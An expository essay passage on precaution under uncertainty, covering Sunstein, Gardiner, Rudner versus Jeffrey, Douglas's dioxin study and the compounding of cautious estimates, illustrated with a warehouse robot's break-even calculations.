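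Suppose the robot's designers begin with the rule "avoid any route where a known mechanism could break the robot". This rules out both the paint and the forklift aisle, so the rule isn't consistent. If they limit it to routes with at least a 5% chance of breaking the robot, and the chance in the forklift aisle is much lower, the rule forbids only the paint. Asking a worker might protect the robot as well as the detour does, but more efficiently, which would be a reason to ask instead.

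This answers the charge that the principle must contradict itself. But the designers still had to make the comparison that Sunstein wanted, because they couldn't set the 5% limit until they had compared the risks of both routes.

Stephen Gardiner proposed narrower conditions in 2006, adapting John Rawls's account of when people should choose the option with the best worst case. He considers caution justified when decision-makers have little or no reliable information about probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose another option. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic.

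The last condition is essential for an agent with a simplicity prior, which gives some probability to every danger a program can describe. If the robot considered them all, it would have to plan for the possibility that taking the detour ends the world. Hopster, writing about climate uncertainty, reports wide agreement that precaution is justified only when the threat is realistic. A threat can be realistic without being proven, as with a rotten board that might be hidden under the paint.

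When Gardiner's conditions hold, maximizing expected value usually leads to caution as well. If a crossing gains 1 and a disaster loses 10,000, the robot should cross only when the probability of disaster is below 1 in 10,001. A rough estimate is enough to show that the risk on an unfamiliar surface is probably higher than that. The worst-case rule is then a convenient shortcut, because the designers don't have to settle whether the risk is 1% or 6%.

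Some precautionary rules require caution even where standard decision theory would recommend taking the risk. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for such rules. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a few practices from navigation do better. This approach would suit an engineer who prefers specific safeguards to one general principle.

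### Should caution change the belief?

All these rules take probabilities as given and adjust the choice of action. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the stakes should also affect what a scientist accepts as true.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists must make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

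Jeffrey replies that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave it to whoever makes the decision to weigh the stakes. A test might show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus, but the result doesn't determine whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys.

Suppose there is a 99.5% chance that the batch is safe. If a useful dose has a benefit of 1 and infecting a child has a harm of 1,000, a doctor needs to be about 99.9% sure that the batch is safe, so she should refuse it. If infecting a monkey has a harm of 50, a vet needs to be only 98% sure, so he should use it. Both can decide correctly if the laboratory reports the 99.5% probability, but a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of them.

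Rudner anticipated this reply. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.5%, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answers that accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job, even when they are hypotheses about probabilities. He admits that his view has practical difficulties and doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

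Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* gives a stronger reason to doubt that scientists can leave others to weigh the consequences of error. The philosopher Carl Hempel used "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas points out that scientists take such risks when they choose a method or classify their data, long before they have a final probability to report.

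Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin for two years and looked for tumours. Experts who later examined the same slides of liver tissue counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Their count made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its rules.

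A pathologist in a dioxin study who calls every borderline slide cancerous will rarely miss a tumour but may cause unnecessary regulation, while one who calls them all harmless may leave the public exposed. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally reduce bias, but at the higher doses the liver damage visible on the slides revealed which rats had been dosed. Douglas concludes that pathologists should weigh the consequences of each error when the evidence leaves a choice open. She doesn't think values count as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

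Engineers make similar choices when they label a robot's recordings. Suppose 1,000 crossings include 2 falls and 10 slips that could be labeled either way. The estimated risk of a fall is 0.2% if the engineers ignore the slips and 1.2% if they count them. If a safe crossing gains 1 and a fall loses 100, the robot breaks even at a risk of about 0.99%, so the labels determine whether it crosses.

The engineers could follow Jeffrey and report both figures, along with the reason for the difference. This is easier for a program than for a scientific adviser, because one part of the program can give another part a full set of probabilities. But a project may involve hundreds of such judgements, and nobody can report every alternative.

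Similar limits affect advice between people. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for government advisers, partly because of how they must report their results. For example, if an adviser has to choose between "likely" and "very likely", and her estimate falls near the boundary, she has to decide which error would be worse.

Jeffrey's approach is still the better default for an agent that makes many kinds of decision, because one estimate without a bias towards caution can be used for all of them. Douglas's argument applies to the judgements that engineers have to make themselves. They should record which way they leaned, so that nobody who later uses their work makes the same adjustment again.

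### Counting the stakes twice

Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* describes what can happen when people at different stages are all cautious. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks using a cautious assumption at each step. For example, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity and used results from the most sensitive strain of animal. The officials who set the rules usually saw only the resulting upper estimate.

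If a cancer risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one to be cautious, the final estimate is 2^5 = 32 times too high. Officials may then add a safety margin because cancer is so serious, without knowing that the estimate already includes one.

The same thing can happen inside a robot. Suppose an unbiased estimate of the chance of a fall is 1%, crossing safely gains 10, and a fall loses 100. Crossing is worthwhile if the chance of a fall is below 9.1%, so the robot should cross. The designers might multiply the estimate by 5 because a fall would be so bad. They might also have the robot use the highest probability in a range that extends to three times whatever estimate it receives.

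| Adjustment | Probability the robot uses | Value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | +8.9 | Cross |
| Inflated estimate | 5% | +4.5 | Cross |
| Worst case in the range | 3% | +6.7 | Cross |
| Both | 15% | −6.5 | Detour |

Either adjustment alone leaves the decision unchanged, but together they reverse it. With both, the robot crosses only if the unadjusted estimate of the chance of a fall is below about 0.6%. A robot with no adjustments would use the same limit if the penalty for a fall were 1,640. The designers have made the robot act as if a fall were more than 16 times as bad as they think it is, though 1,640 doesn't appear in their code.

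Exaggerated estimates can also lead an agency to address the wrong hazard. Suppose it can deal with only one of two hazards. One will kill 1 person and the other 10, but cautious assumptions multiply the first figure by 32 and the second by 2. The agency compares 32 with 20 and deals with the smaller hazard. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that cautious estimates may raise the total risk in this way.

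The same National Academies volume reports the case for putting caution into the estimate. Many analysts think that wrongly declaring something safe is much worse than raising a false alarm, and Talbot Page made a formal argument for conservative estimates in 1978. But the break-even rule already accounts for the difference between those errors through G and L. Adjusting the estimate for that difference as well makes sense only if the people making the decision won't take it into account.

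Raising an estimate isn't always double counting. If the robot's sensors miss half of all falls, the designers should double the recorded rate. To test a correction, they can ask whether they would still make it if falls were harmless. They would still correct for the faulty sensors, because that correction is based on evidence. Any correction they would drop reflects the stakes and belongs in L.

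### Conditions for leaning towards the fallback

Extra caution is most justified when the possible harm is severe and permanent. When the harm would be minor or reversible, caution mainly stops the agent from learning. For example, a chess program that avoids every opening it hasn't played before can at most save itself some lost games, and it may never find a better opening.

The fallback must also be safe when the agent uses it. For example, an insulin pump might stop whenever its glucose readings look unreliable. Stopping for a few minutes is usually harmless, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill if the pump stays off all night. Its designers would have to compare the risk of continuing to deliver insulin with the risk of leaving the pump off, which grows over time.

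For caution to be justified, what the agent gives up should be small compared with the harm it avoids. If the warehouse robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, crossing safely might gain 50, while a fall loses 100. The robot should then accept a risk of falling of up to one in three. A robot that considers only the worst case for its own route would still take the detour at a risk of 6%, and the patient might die.

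Uncertainty about the probability matters only if the realistic range includes the break-even limit. Suppose the robot's owners have records of a million crossings of the same kind of painted floor, with 20 falls. The risk is close to 0.002%, far below the limit of 0.99%. Adding a margin for uncertainty would then lose them deliveries without protecting the robot from anything they have reason to fear.

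There should also be some way for the caution to end. Suppose nobody will ever look under the paint, and the robot will pass it every day. On the original odds, the patch either always holds or always gives way, so one safe crossing would settle the question. If the robot will pass N times, trying it on the first day is worth

(16N − 100) / 17

in total, ignoring any discount for later rewards. This is positive from the seventh trip onwards. The detour was right for a robot that would pass the paint once, but a robot that will pass it every day for a year should try the crossing, unless it can ask someone first.

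Finally, the people responsible for the agent need to agree on where to add caution. Suppose the best estimate of the risk is 0.1%, and the sensor supplier, the robot's maker and the warehouse each triple it to be safe. One adjustment gives 0.3% and two give 0.9%, both below the limit of 0.99%. The third raises the estimate to 2.7%, so the robot refuses to cross the floor even though the original estimate was about a tenth of the limit.
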